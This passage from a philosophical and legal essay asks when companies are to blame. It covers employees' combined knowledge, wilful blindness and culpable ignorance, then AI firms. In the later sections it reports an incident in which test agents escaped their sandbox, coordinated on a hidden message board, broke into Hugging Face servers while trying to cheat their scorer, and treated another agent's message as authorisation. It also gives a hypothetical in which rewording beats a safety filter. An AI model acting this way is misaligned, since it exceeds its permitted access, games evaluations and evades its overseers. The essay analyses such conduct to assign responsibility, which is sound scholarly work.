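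The directing-mind doctrine is also a poor guide to which companies are agents in their own right. Under it, courts can easily convict firms where one person decides everything, but they hardly ever convict firms that divide up the work of forming judgments, which are better candidates for agency on List and Pettit's argument.

*Meridian* doesn't support French's view, although both use rules to settle when a decision counts as the company's. French thinks these rules reveal what the company itself did, whereas Lord Hoffmann thought that "there is in fact no such thing as the company as such", only rules about whose acts count. On Hoffmann's approach, a manager's knowledge can belong to the company under one statute and not under another, depending on what Parliament was trying to achieve. Whether a company is a moral agent can't depend on Parliament's aims.

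Under the organisational rules, the verdicts differ between the two versions because the executives ran the firm differently. The natural reading is that the firm itself was at fault in the second version, since it could have stopped rewarding haste and did not. This is close to Donaldson's requirement that a moral agent be able to control its own policies. An individualist can reply that "the way senior management organised things" is shorthand for many small failings by many executives. The law does not rule this out, but it does not require a jury to find those failings and add them up.

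### What a conviction shows about moral fault

Until 1846, English law let juries declare an object forfeit if it had caused a death, such as a cart or a railway engine. This does not show that the objects had moral duties. Legal liability can serve many purposes, so a legal rule is evidence of moral fault only if lawmakers adopted it because they thought the fault was there.

Courts and governments have justified corporate liability largely on practical grounds. In 1909 the US Supreme Court pointed out that punishing only individuals had not stopped the rebates, and called corporate liability "the only means of effectually controlling the subject-matter". The Home Office's *Criminal Justice Bill Summary Impact Assessment* (2023), for a bill that preceded the 2026 Act, listed deterring corporate crime among the bill's intended benefits. The government also wanted the law to treat large and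 small businesses alike. None of these reasons depends on moral fault, and neither do the reasons for making companies pay compensation.

Someone who cared only about deterrence would want the law to include a defence for companies with adequate procedures, because it gives companies a reason to adopt them. The defence is therefore not evidence that the law follows moral fault, though it may seem to be, since a company with such procedures has done what one could ask of it.

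The legal scholar Herbert Packer argued that punishing people who were not at fault is useless, because someone who did not realise they were doing anything criminal does not need deterring, and unjust, because a conviction carries a stigma. His argument about deterrence is weaker for companies, which can respond to the threat of strict liability by checking their work more carefully. If a company is not a moral agent, convicting it can't be unjust to the company, but it can be unjust to the people it harms. *Seeing the elephant* points out that some shareholders will have bought their shares after the crime, and that employees and suppliers may suffer too. Deterrence may justify this, but those who defend corporate punishment purely as a deterrent have to admit that it works by harming people who did nothing wrong.

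The organisational offences are somewhat better evidence about morality, because juries have to answer a question that moral critics also ask. To decide whether a company's arrangements fell far below a reasonable standard, they have to consider what the company should have done. Their ability to do this suggests that the idea of organisational fault is clear enough to use, although they may really be judging the conduct of the people in charge.

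Recent laws on frontier AI also place safety duties on the developer as an entity. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, discuss the European Union's AI Act, which imposes obligations on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations has the high-impact capabilities that put it in this class. Providers must evaluate such models, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. These duties apply before anyone is harmed and do not depend on finding a careless manager. But a provider can in principle be a single human being, so the Act does not treat companies as a special kind of agent.

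A firm can be negligent even if its rivals are no more careful. Kierans and colleagues mention an American case of 1932 in which a tugboat owner breached the duty of care by not having a working radio receiver on board, although tugs commonly went without one. By the same reasoning, an AI firm could be negligent for skipping a safety test that every other firm in the industry also skips.

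## How the law decides what a company knew

The product manager who skipped the test on children's doses knew that she had skipped it, but in a large firm the facts that make a product dangerous may be spread across several teams, so that nobody knows all of them. Many offences require knowledge or recklessness. A person is reckless if they are aware of a serious risk and take it without good reason, and negligent if they should have noticed the risk but didn't. The law usually treats negligence as less serious. So a company whose staff never put the facts together may be guilty of a lesser offence, or of none, unless a court can combine what they each knew.

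### The Bank of New England

In *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987), Judge Bownes, writing for a federal appeals court, approved adding together what individual employees knew to decide what a company knew. American banks had to report any cash transaction over $10,000 within 15 days. On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, a customer, James McDonough, handed a single teller between two and four cheques, each for less than $10,000, and left with more than $10,000 in cash. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until May 1985, after it received a grand jury subpoena.

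Failing to report was a crime only if it was wilful, so prosecutors had to show that the bank knew the rule covered withdrawals like McDonough's. The trial judge told the jury that "the bank's knowledge is the totality of what all of the employees know" through their work. If one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, a second knew another part and a third knew the rest, the bank knew all of it. The bank objected that the jury could then convict it merely for having a poor communications network. Bownes replied that large companies divide up knowledge just as they divide up work, and called the instruction "not only proper but necessary". The appeals court upheld the bank's convictions on all 31 counts. The jury had acquitted McDonough and two head tellers.

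However, the judge let the jury combine only the employees' knowledge. To convict the bank, the jury also had to find either that some employee had wilfully failed to report a withdrawal, or that the failure resulted from "flagrant organizational indifference". On the second point, she told the jurors to consider what the bank had done to teach its staff the law and check that they followed it. Under these instructions, a jury should acquit a bank that had made a decent effort to do so and whose employees each innocently knew one part of the rule.

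The prosecution hardly needed to combine what different employees knew. A former teller testified that a head teller knew the withdrawals had to be reported and had once chosen not to report one because McDonough was "a good customer". Other employees suspected that he was a bookmaker deliberately avoiding the reporting rule. If the jury believed this, some people at the bank knew everything that mattered. The case therefore weakly supports the idea that several innocent people's knowledge can add up to a guilty mind.

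### Why other courts refuse to add

English judges rejected the idea in the same year. When relatives of the Herald's victims went to court over the inquest, Lord Justice Bingham accepted that a company might be guilty of manslaughter, but he would not combine the faults of several people to establish its guilt.

Some American courts have also resisted combining what different employees knew. In 2010 a federal appeals court in Washington overturned a verdict that Science Applications International Corporation, a government contractor, had knowingly made false claims for payment while hiding conflicts of interest. The trial judge had told the jury that the company knew whatever its employees collectively knew. The appeals court held that this instruction was wrong under the False Claims Act, because it allowed a jury to find guilty knowledge by combining facts that different employees had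 innocently held. In a 2004 securities fraud case, another appeals court required that the officials who made or approved a false statement have the necessary state of mind themselves, and refused to combine the knowledge of everyone at the company.

Logic supports these courts. Suppose Ann knows that Tom's flight leaves at noon, and Bob knows that Tom plans to reach the airport at two. Together they have enough information to work out that Tom will miss his flight, but if they never talk, nobody knows that he will. The instruction in the bank's case treats what a company could have worked out as something it already knew.

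List and Pettit's theory also counts against simply adding up what employees know, because a fact known to a junior engineer is not yet a judgment reached through the company's procedures. But under the theory, a company can also know something that no employee knows. If a firm's software combines three teams' test results and automatically blocks a release as unsafe, the firm has arguably judged the product unsafe before anyone reads the result.

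### Wilful blindness

If a man suspects that the suitcase he is carrying contains drugs and deliberately doesn't look inside, he can't escape conviction by saying that he didn't know. Lawyers call this wilful blindness. Model jury instructions on the website of the U.S. District Court for the District of Puerto Rico list it as a way of meeting the requirement that a defendant acted "knowingly".

In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court held that a defendant is wilfully blind only if it believes a fact is highly likely to be true and deliberately avoids finding out. Failing to ask an obvious question is not enough. The company in that case had copied a rival's deep fryer and then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying.

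The easiest way to apply this to a company is to find an employee who meets both requirements and attribute that employee's blindness to the company. It is harder to say how a company could deliberately avoid a fact when nobody in it is doing so, but this might happen when a policy outlasts the people who wrote it. Suppose a firm's lawyers ban staff from putting safety worries in writing, because they expect the worries to be well founded and don't want the directors to see them. Ten years later, the lawyers have left and the staff follow the rule out of habit. French could say that the firm is still avoiding the facts for a reason of its own, but a court looking for a guilty individual would not find one.

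### A model, a filter and a release

Suppose a chemistry team at a frontier AI firm finds that a new model can give real help with making a nerve agent. The team isn't worried, because it assumes a filter will block such answers. Another team finds that simple rewording gets past the filter one time in five. It isn't worried either, because it believes the model knows nothing very dangerous. Each team tells the release manager that it has found no reason to delay, and she approves the release. A user then makes the nerve agent and kills six people. Assume it is a crime to release a model knowing that it gives the public this kind of help.

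If a company knows whatever any of its employees knows through their work, the firm knew both that the model could help and that the filter had failed. But no employee knew that the public could get the help, so under this rule the firm did not know it either. It is odd to say that the firm knew both facts but not what obviously follows from them. The rule leads to this result because it credits the firm with each team's knowledge even if the teams never speak to each other.

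Under the instruction in the bank's case, the firm knew that the public could get the help, though a crime that requires wilfulness would also require flagrant indifference or a guilty employee. Under the Washington court's approach, the firm did not know this. Under the directing-mind doctrine, it did not know even the two separate facts unless they had reached someone at the top.

Nobody was wilfully blind, because nobody suspected the truth. But suppose an engineer on the filter team had emailed the release manager to ask what chemistry information the model could produce, and she had cancelled the meeting where she would have heard the answer because she thought it would probably be alarming. She would have been wilfully blind. An American federal court could treat her state of mind as the firm's, but an English court applying the directing-mind doctrine probably could not.

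In either version, the firm ought to have known. Anyone deciding whether to release a model should want to know what it can do and whether its safeguards work, and the firm could have combined the findings in a one-hour meeting.

Recklessness requires less information than knowledge does, because a person need only be aware of a risk. Someone who has half the facts often knows enough to ask about the rest. The chemistry team knew that the public's safety depended on a filter whose test results it had not seen. If the head of that team had also approved the release, she might have been reckless without learning that the filter was weak.

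### What OpenAI's staff knew about the Tumbler Ridge shooter

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at the local secondary school, and then killed herself. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account in June 2025 because of violent content. It did not tell the police, and she later opened a second account.

The lawsuits that followed allege that OpenAI's leaders knew of the warning signs. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026), teachers, students and a principal filed complaints in California in September. The complaints allege that OpenAI's automated system flagged the account for "gun violence activity and attack planning", that a safety team then recommended going to the police, and that the company's leaders overruled the team. They also claim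 that the decision lay with Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the original decision.

The plaintiffs' accounts differ on how many employees were worried. In a claim filed in British Columbia in March, one family alleged that around 12 employees saw a "risk of serious harm to others", as quoted in Western Standard's *Law firm provides update on Tumbler Ridge family pursuing civil claims*. CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooting victims' families suing ChatGPT parent company in California* (2026) reported that the family dropped that claim to sue in California. By November, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026), the plaintiffs were saying that two employees who reviewed the account had seen a credible threat and recommended contacting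 the Canadian authorities. The two figures may describe different groups, such as the reviewers and everyone who joined the later discussion.

OpenAI says it concluded that the case did not meet its threshold for telling the police, an "imminent and credible risk". If its staff had read the messages, any rule that attributes employees' knowledge to the company implies that OpenAI knew what the messages contained. The dispute is mostly about how OpenAI judged them. If the reviewers saw a credible threat and someone with authority decided otherwise, then on French's or Pettit's account the company judged that the threat fell below the threshold. OpenAI could still be to blame, just as a person who dismisses a competent friend's warning without good reason is to blame for the mistake. It would matter what the leaders heard and why they disagreed. The threshold may also have been at fault, because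 someone can have a credible plan for an attack months away. After the shooting, according to Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*, OpenAI committed to notifying the authorities about credible threats.

The province of British Columbia also sued in September, asserting, as Owen (2026) reported in *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*, that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". (The RCMP is Canada's national police force.)

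In November OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the court to dismiss 41 suits. Infobae reports that they argue that none of the more than 10,000 messages on the account mentioned the school, which bears on what OpenAI could have known. It reports that they also deny that OpenAI had a duty to warn anyone. Californian psychotherapists must sometimes protect people whom their patients threaten, but OpenAI's lawyers say that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. If the court accepts this, OpenAI could win regardless of what it knew, but it could still have had a moral duty to warn. *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) reports that OpenAI also argues that the US Constitution protects conversations with AI in the same way as books and video games.

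More evidence about what OpenAI knew may soon become public. On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep most of the chat material sealed and ordered the parties to file unredacted complaints by 8 December, Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) reported. British Columbia's privacy commissioner has also ordered OpenAI to hand over its policies and records about the shooter. OpenAI is challenging that order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

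### The Florida proceedings

Florida's cases began with a different shooting, in April 2025, when a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University. Prosecutors have charged Phoenix Ikner with murder, and his trial is due to start in June 2027. After reviewing Ikner's conversations with ChatGPT, the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI in April 2026. His office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026) explains the legal theory that anyone who aids or counsels a crime may be as guilty as the person who commits it.

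The investigators subpoenaed OpenAI's policies and training materials on users who threaten to harm themselves or others, and on reporting crimes to the police. They also demanded a list of everyone who worked on ChatGPT and organisational charts for three dates, including the day of the shooting. The policies could show what OpenAI had told its staff to look for, and the charts could show who would have received a warning. These documents would be useful for finding a guilty individual and for showing that the company had organised itself badly.

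An OpenAI spokeswoman said that ChatGPT had given factual answers widely available online and had not encouraged anything illegal (Schneider, 2026, *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI to see if ChatGPT is responsible*). She added that the company had shared information with police on its own initiative.

In June Uthmeier brought a civil suit against OpenAI and Altman, alleging deceptive practices, negligence, failure to warn the public and public nuisance. Altman's knowledge is central to the suit. LBC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over AI safety* reports the allegation that OpenAI's own documents had warned since at least 2023 that its model could coach people in committing crimes, and that Altman overruled the safety staff. If a court accepted this, it would not need to combine what different employees knew, because the chief executive is the person most likely to count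 as a company's directing mind. OpenAI responded that ChatGPT is a general-purpose tool that hundreds of millions of people use for legitimate purposes, and that the company continually strengthens its safeguards.

On 28 September Uthmeier asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards and approval. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) quotes his claim in the filing that the defendants "admit that they provide a service without fully knowing how it works". OpenAI answered that it had already paused training its most capable models and would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

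The claim about not fully knowing is unusual, because ignorance normally helps a defendant. Someone who knows that a machine can hurt people, and that they don't understand it, is aware of a risk and can be reckless. But doctors prescribe some drugs that nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that they are safe enough. The claim therefore depends on whether OpenAI had good enough evidence about how its models behave, even if nobody could explain the behaviour.

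As of early December 2026, no criminal charge against OpenAI or ruling on the September request had been reported. Victims' families and survivors are also suing OpenAI in federal court in Florida, and in late November the company asked the court to dismiss their amended suits, as Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*.

### Whether a company can be to blame for not knowing

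In *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), the philosopher Holly Smith discusses a doctor who damages a premature baby's eyes by giving it too much oxygen. He doesn't know this is dangerous, but would have if he had kept up with his medical journals. Smith separates his earlier failure to learn from the later harmful act, and asks whether being to blame for the first makes him to blame for the second.

An AI firm whose teams never compare their findings differs from the doctor because it already has the information. It is more like a woman who writes a friend's nut allergy in her notebook, forgets it and serves him a peanut sauce. If she knows her memory is poor, she should check the notebook before she cooks. A large company always has a similar problem, because what one team learns does not reach the others unless someone passes it on. It therefore needs a way to check what its staff know before it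 does anything dangerous.

Gideon Rosen, in *Culpability and Ignorance* (2003), sets a stricter standard. He argues that people are to blame for acting in ignorance only if the ignorance results from something they did knowing it was wrong. The firm in the example may have designed its release procedure years ago, when no model contained any knowledge of dangerous chemistry, and it may have been nobody's job to update it. In that case nobody knowingly did wrong, and Rosen would have to excuse the firm. But he would also have to excuse many careless people, including drivers who never thought to check their mirrors.

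The Law Commission's test for carelessness is more plausible. It excuses someone who lacked the intelligence or experience to see an obvious risk. The firm can't easily use that excuse, because its staff had already done the hard work of discovering both facts, and its managers could have connected the two by calling a meeting.

A company ought to know whatever a sensible procedure for the decision at hand would have brought to light. That clearly includes test results on the model and its filter, but probably not a worry that an engineer mentioned once to a friend over lunch, unless the engineer had no better way to raise it. Expecting a company to know everything its staff know would be less fair, because thousands of employees learn far more each day than any board could read, and it is easy to pick out the two facts that mattered after a disaster has happened.

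An individualist could accept all this and say the fault belongs to whoever should have improved the procedure. That seems right if improving it was someone's job, but less so if no one had that job, as with safety at P&O.

Culpable ignorance is still usually less bad than knowledge, and the bank was right to object to treating them as the same. How much less depends partly on what the company would have done if it had known. If the release manager would have stopped the release once she saw both findings, and the firm would have backed her, the firm's fault was in how it shared information. If the firm would have released the model anyway, its ignorance does little to excuse it.

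## When the company's AI systems do the acting

When a crew sails a ferry with its doors open or a manager skips a safety test, a person has acted, and the question is whether the company acted too. A firm's AI agents, however, can cause harm that no employee ordered or even knew about. In that case, the firm may have done the harm, allowed it, or done neither.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. Many reached the internet anyway, and some broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an unreleased research model accounted for most of this activity, and no human directed it.

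OpenAI let in outside investigators from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

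The agents mainly seem to have been trying to find out how OpenAI scored the test. Many had impossible tasks, and they had already found a way to cheat but expected the scorer to detect it. The scorer would not have detected it, so the attack gained them nothing.

OpenAI had run the test without the safeguards it applies to its public products. In a later experiment, the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT reduced its tendency to break into other systems, in some cases by a factor of 100 or more. OpenAI also had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but it did not run them on this test. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But it improved them after the breach with this kind of behaviour in mind, so the monitors it had in July might have done worse.

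The company also had warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and Axios reports that on-call staff decided the test could continue. In early July, agents caused an outage. The leaders who dealt with it did not realize how extensively the agents had been communicating, and testing resumed after some repairs.

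The information about the safeguards and warnings comes from OpenAI itself. METR studied the agents' behaviour, mostly over one week in July, and did not examine how OpenAI had handled the matter. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report, though METR says it disclosed in the report any removal that mattered to the conclusions.

### The system as a tool

If a factory's press crushes a visitor's hand, the injury results from the factory running the press, and the question of whether the press had authority to do it doesn't arise. If AI agents are tools like the press, the attack was something OpenAI did unintentionally. OpenAI meant to run the test, and running the test set off the attack. Similarly, the ferry officer meant to begin the crossing, and in doing so he unintentionally took his ship to sea with its doors open.

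Under French's recognition rules, OpenAI decided to run the test but did not decide to attack Hugging Face, because nobody put an attack through any company procedure. Pettit's control condition gives a similar result. OpenAI could not steer each agent during the test, but it controlled beforehand whether the test ran, on which machines and with which monitors.

The weakness of this model is that AI systems, unlike a press, can look for another way to do a task when the first way fails. METR describes one agent that handed out hundreds of assignments to others. By List's test, which is based on the best explanation of a system's behaviour, these systems seem to have been intentional agents, since it is hard to explain how hundreds of them divided their work without mentioning their goals.

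### The system as an employee

The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis (2022), in *Employed Algorithms*, proposes that a company "employs" an algorithm if the company has substantial control over it and benefits substantially from it. The company should then be liable for harm the algorithm causes, just as if a human employee had caused it. Part of the reason, which Diamantis also gives in *Algorithms Acting Badly*, is that companies are in the best position to correct both their employees and their software.

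OpenAI benefited from the test because it wanted to know what its models could do. Whether it controlled the agents is harder to say, because they had escaped the limits it set. But if their escape counted against liability, companies would be responsible for software only while it stayed within its limits. "Control" should therefore mean the power to train a system, decide where it runs and shut it down, all of which OpenAI had.

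Even then, respondeat superior would not clearly make OpenAI guilty, because it requires that the employee intend at least partly to benefit the company. An AI agent that cheats on a test is trying to pass, but its cheating makes the results less reliable for the company.

French would treat the agents as employees acting without authority. One agent noted that running its code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised and paused, but went ahead when another agent posted a message telling it to, which it took for authorisation. OpenAI's procedures gave neither agent the power to approve an attack, so this was no more a company decision than if two clerks had approved each other's expenses. On Pettit's account, a company controls its staff partly by supervising them and stopping those who break the rules. OpenAI had systems that could supervise its agents in this way, but left those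 systems switched off.

The comparison with employees fails on whether anyone besides the company is to blame. An employee who hacks another company without orders deserves much of the blame himself. Porter, Ryan and colleagues hold in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) that AI systems can cause harm and have tasks, but cannot have duties, because they cannot choose not to act as they do.

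That reason is open to doubt. Some of OpenAI's agents found the message board, called what was happening there unethical and declined to take part. On List's account, such a system might well have alternatives to choose from. But List also thinks responsibility requires a capacity for moral judgment, and a few sentences of moral reasoning are weak evidence of that capacity.

### The system as part of the company's mind

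In *The Extended Corporate Mind*, Diamantis begins with the idea that a person's mind includes anything that helps them think to a sufficient degree, such as a calculator or a card index of contacts. He proposes that a company's mind likewise includes the algorithms it thinks with.

Writing on Oxford Law Blogs (2019), Diamantis explains that the law usually looks for a company's knowledge and purposes in its employees. If a bank's trading software learns on its own to trade on inside information, there may be no employee who knew or intended it, and the bank escapes liability for conduct that would be criminal if its traders had done it. Diamantis worries that this rewards companies for automating work before the software is safe. Under his rule, the law would treat a company that uses algorithms in employees' roles as having the same mental states as a company that behaved the same way through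 employees.

The theories of corporate agency fit this model well in ordinary cases. Suppose a lender's rules allow software to approve mortgages without human review. An approval follows the lender's procedure, so on French's theory it is the lender's decision. On Pettit's theory, the software is part of how the lender forms its judgments and controls its lending.

OpenAI's agents were in a different position, because the company was examining them and did not rely on them to make any decision. If their states counted as the company's, OpenAI would have known about the attack while it was happening, even though its staff did not connect its agents with Hugging Face until 20 July. That is hard to believe, for much the same reason that a company does not know everything its employees collectively know. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) proposes formal measures of what a company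 using AI knows, which courts could examine. Any such measure would have to distinguish the systems a company relies on from those it merely runs.

Diamantis does not claim that software has a mind, so individualists can accept his rule. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, notes that Velasquez accepts that people can declare that something should be treated as if it had intentions, as the law commonly does. Diamantis's rule is such a declaration. It may be a good one, but it gives no reason to think that a company literally knows the information its software holds.

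### Whether anyone answers for the attack

The attack was probably not OpenAI's act on the employee and extended-mind models, and it was an unintended act on the tool model. No person ordered or foresaw it, and the agents are probably not moral agents. So there may seem to be what philosophers call a responsibility gap, where nobody can be held fully responsible for something that a human being would be responsible for if he had done it. Fourie observes that nobody has attributed the unauthorised acts in the recent incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic to the companies or to the developers who set up the tests.

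Someone can be responsible for the arrangements that made an act possible without being responsible for the act. A zoo with a weak gate is to blame when its tiger gets out, even if it could not have predicted whom the tiger would bite. OpenAI had built barriers around its agents, so it had foreseen that they might reach places they shouldn't. It could be to blame without foreseeing that they would reach Hugging Face in particular. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting round the limits of their environment, so it had helped teach them to get past barriers. It gave them 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Nearly all the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198.

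OpenAI has a partial defence. It had tested its barriers, and the agents got past them through flaws nobody knew about. Testing what a model could do without safeguards may also require running it without some of them. These points might excuse a first escape. They are a much weaker excuse after late May, when people at OpenAI had seen agents reach the internet, and they do not explain why the monitors were off.

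The people who noticed the problem in May and the leaders who dealt with the outage in July may each have partial excuses, since neither group had all the information. OpenAI says it is now making clearer rules about when staff must escalate a concern, who must respond and who can stop or restart a run. After the most serious alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. These reforms suggest that the decision structure had a gap, similar to the missing safety job at P&O.

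State officials have also focused on the company's oversight and safeguards. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena over OpenAI's "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards". The accusation is not yet a finding, but it could succeed without anyone showing that OpenAI itself attacked Hugging Face.

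A person who deliberately broke into the same servers would deserve more blame than OpenAI does for careless testing. This difference does not show that part of the gap is still open, because the extra blame need not fall on anyone. If the agents, like the tiger, could not have held back for moral reasons, they did no wrong, and the only wrong was in the testing, so there is no further guilt for a person to bear.

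A duty not to endanger the public concerns the risks a company imposes, so it applies to the testing no matter whose act the attack was. OpenAI started the agents, so it did more than fail to stop an outside danger. It would have imposed the same risk even if the agents had stayed where they belonged. Whether the risk was one of serious harm depends on what the agents might have reached, not only on the code and credentials they took. That range was wide. According to Axios, the agents also got into systems used by a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and into OpenAI's own internal systems.

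### List's proposal for high-stakes AI

List thinks companies and autonomous AI systems are alike in an important way, because each can be an agent whose acts we cannot fully attribute to any human being. In *Group Responsibility* (2019), he argues that holding group agents responsible may avoid some of the gaps that arise when individuals are not responsible enough for a collective harm. In a 2021 article, he asks what would avoid similar gaps when AI systems cause harm.

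According to *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, his answer is that regulators should permit autonomous AI in high-stakes settings, such as many uses in medicine, finance and war, only if it meets at least one of two conditions. The first is that the system can itself function as a moral agent, which requires the ability to make moral judgments and act on them, as well as the relevant knowledge and control over what it does. The second is that someone has agreed in advance to take over liability for it.

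The first condition would give the public less protection than it appears to, because something can be fit to be held responsible and still be dangerous, as many people are. It is also unclear how an AI system could make amends. List thinks companies must be able to hold money to compensate those they harm, but *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* points out that an AI system's developer would probably hold the money for it, which would just be ordinary corporate responsibility.

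The same article objects that the second condition is unfair. If nobody is fully responsible for a harm, it seems wrong to pick someone and make them pay as if they were. A company's members at least make up the company, whereas an AI system isn't made up of people. Some medical software keeps changing after it is sold, so neither its makers nor the hospital may be able to keep track of the changes. A no-fault insurance scheme could compensate patients without having to blame anyone.

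These points are persuasive about the hospital, but much less so about a company that trains a system, runs it on its own machines, profits from it and can switch it off. Making that company pay for the damage is fair because it chose to take the risk, and doing so does not require claiming that the company committed the attack. Insurance would also compensate the victims, but it would give firms little reason to leave their monitors on unless careless firms paid higher premiums.

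### When software does the company's own work

Diamantis predicted on Oxford Law Blogs that algorithms would replace employees as the leading cause of harm by companies. Suppose AI systems came to lead a quarter of the research at a frontier AI firm, and people only supervised that part. Theories of corporate agency would then have to deal with a company in which people do much less.

French's rules could fairly easily still apply when AI systems act for the company. He described the decision structure as combining the intentions and acts of individual people, but a rule about which reviews a decision must pass can work whether a person or a program does the reviewing.

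Pettit's theory faces more difficulty. He thinks a company can make moral judgments because its members can put moral questions on the agenda. A human researcher who is uneasy about an experiment can go to her manager. When some agents withdrew from the attack on Hugging Face, the others carried on. If software replaces the people who would have objected, it must raise concerns with someone who can act on them, or the company will lose its ability to respond to moral reasons. Porter and colleagues treat a company's moral agency as reducible to that of its human members, so on their view that agency would depend on fewer and fewer people.

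Automation could also concentrate power at the top. The head of an AI firm needs her senior engineers' support, because they can refuse to publish a model or leave for a rival. If obedient software did their work, she would have one less reason to listen to anyone. The firm might be as large and capable as before, but its judgments would be closer to being hers alone, and so would its duty not to endanger the public.

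## Whether responsibility survives restructuring, mergers and new leaders

A company that has endangered people can change in ways other than replacing its staff with software. In early 1987, shortly before the Herald of Free Enterprise sank, P&O bought the firm that ran the ship. It renamed the firm later that year, and the manslaughter trial did not begin until 1990. By then, someone might have argued that the wrong company was on trial because the firm had new owners, a new name and better habits.

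This defence could mean that the company in 1990 was a different company from the one in 1987, or that it was the same company but no longer deserved blame. A man of 70 is the same person who robbed a shop at 18, but he may deserve less blame now than he did then. If a guilty company splits in two, it is hard to say which half is the original company, but it would be surprising if the split left no company to blame.

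### Tests of whether it is the same company

The simplest test of whether a company still exists is whether it is still legally registered. Courts and creditors need a test this easy to apply. But owners can close a company on Friday and open another on Monday with the same staff in the same building, changing almost nothing except the registration. A buyer can also keep a dormant company's registration and use it to run an unrelated business.

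Another test identifies a corporation by its purpose, but this doesn't distinguish two rival ferry companies. It also makes it hard to explain how Nokia could move from paper to phones and remain the same company.

A company might instead consist of its staff and assets. Diamantis (2018), in *Corporate Essence and Identity in Criminal Law*, compares this idea to the puzzle of the ship of Theseus. The crew replace worn planks until none of the original wood is left, while an admirer collects the old planks and rebuilds the ship from them. Similarly, suppose everyone at a guilty firm leaves over thirty years and they all end up working together at a new firm. If the staff make up the company, the new firm is the guilty one, though most people would probably say the old firm is.

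The remaining test is whether the company's decision structure continues. This fits French's and Pettit's theories best, because they think the moral agent is the organised pattern of judging and acting, which can outlast the people in it. The tests give these answers:

| Test | All staff replaced over 30 years | Split into two firms | Merger of two firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal registration | Same company | Whichever firm keeps the registration | Whichever registration survives, if either does |
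| Purpose | Same company | Possibly both firms | Possibly a continuation of both |
| Staff and assets | Same assets, different staff | Part of the company in each | A combination of both |
| Decision structure | Same company, if new staff learn the old rules | One, both or neither | Whichever firm's rules prevail, if either's do |

The answer "both" causes a logical problem. If each half of a split company is the original company, the halves must be the same company as each other, and they clearly aren't. Diamantis borrows a solution from philosophers who think of things as stretched out in time as well as space. On this view, there were two companies all along, and they shared one history until the split, so we can trace both halves back to the crime. But as Khoury points out in *Individual and Collective Responsibility*, this idea does not explain what makes an earlier and a later stage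 belong to one thing, so we still need a test.

### What the law passes on

American law mostly avoids these puzzles by looking at the form of the deal. Suppose an AI firm sells its models, computers and contracts to another firm for cash. The general rule is that someone who buys a company's assets does not take on its liabilities. This is usually fair, because the seller still exists and has the money, so anyone it has harmed can sue it. The traditional exceptions cover cases where that reason is weak or the buyer has accepted the burden:

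- The buyer agreed to take on the liabilities.
- The sale was really a merger, which lawyers call a de facto merger. Courts ask whether the same people own the business afterwards, whether the seller closed down as soon as it could, whether the buyer took on the debts needed to keep the business running, and whether managers, staff, premises and operations stayed the same.
- The buyer is a mere continuation of the seller. A court quoted in Diamantis's *Successor Identity* called such a buyer "merely a new hat for the seller".
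- The parties arranged the sale to defraud people with claims against the seller.

Courts differ in how they apply these exceptions. Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, generally rejects the de facto merger doctrine. FindLaw's *CERCLA Successor Liability* describes a disagreement about a broader exception, "continuity of enterprise", in cases under the federal hazardous waste cleanup law. Under this exception, a buyer who substantially continues the seller's business can be liable even if the two never had the same shareholders.

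In an ordinary merger, the surviving company takes on the liabilities of the one it absorbs. If someone buys a company's shares instead, the company keeps its liabilities, because it is still the same legal person with a different owner. The new owner may lose what it paid for the shares, but it is not normally liable for the company's debts.

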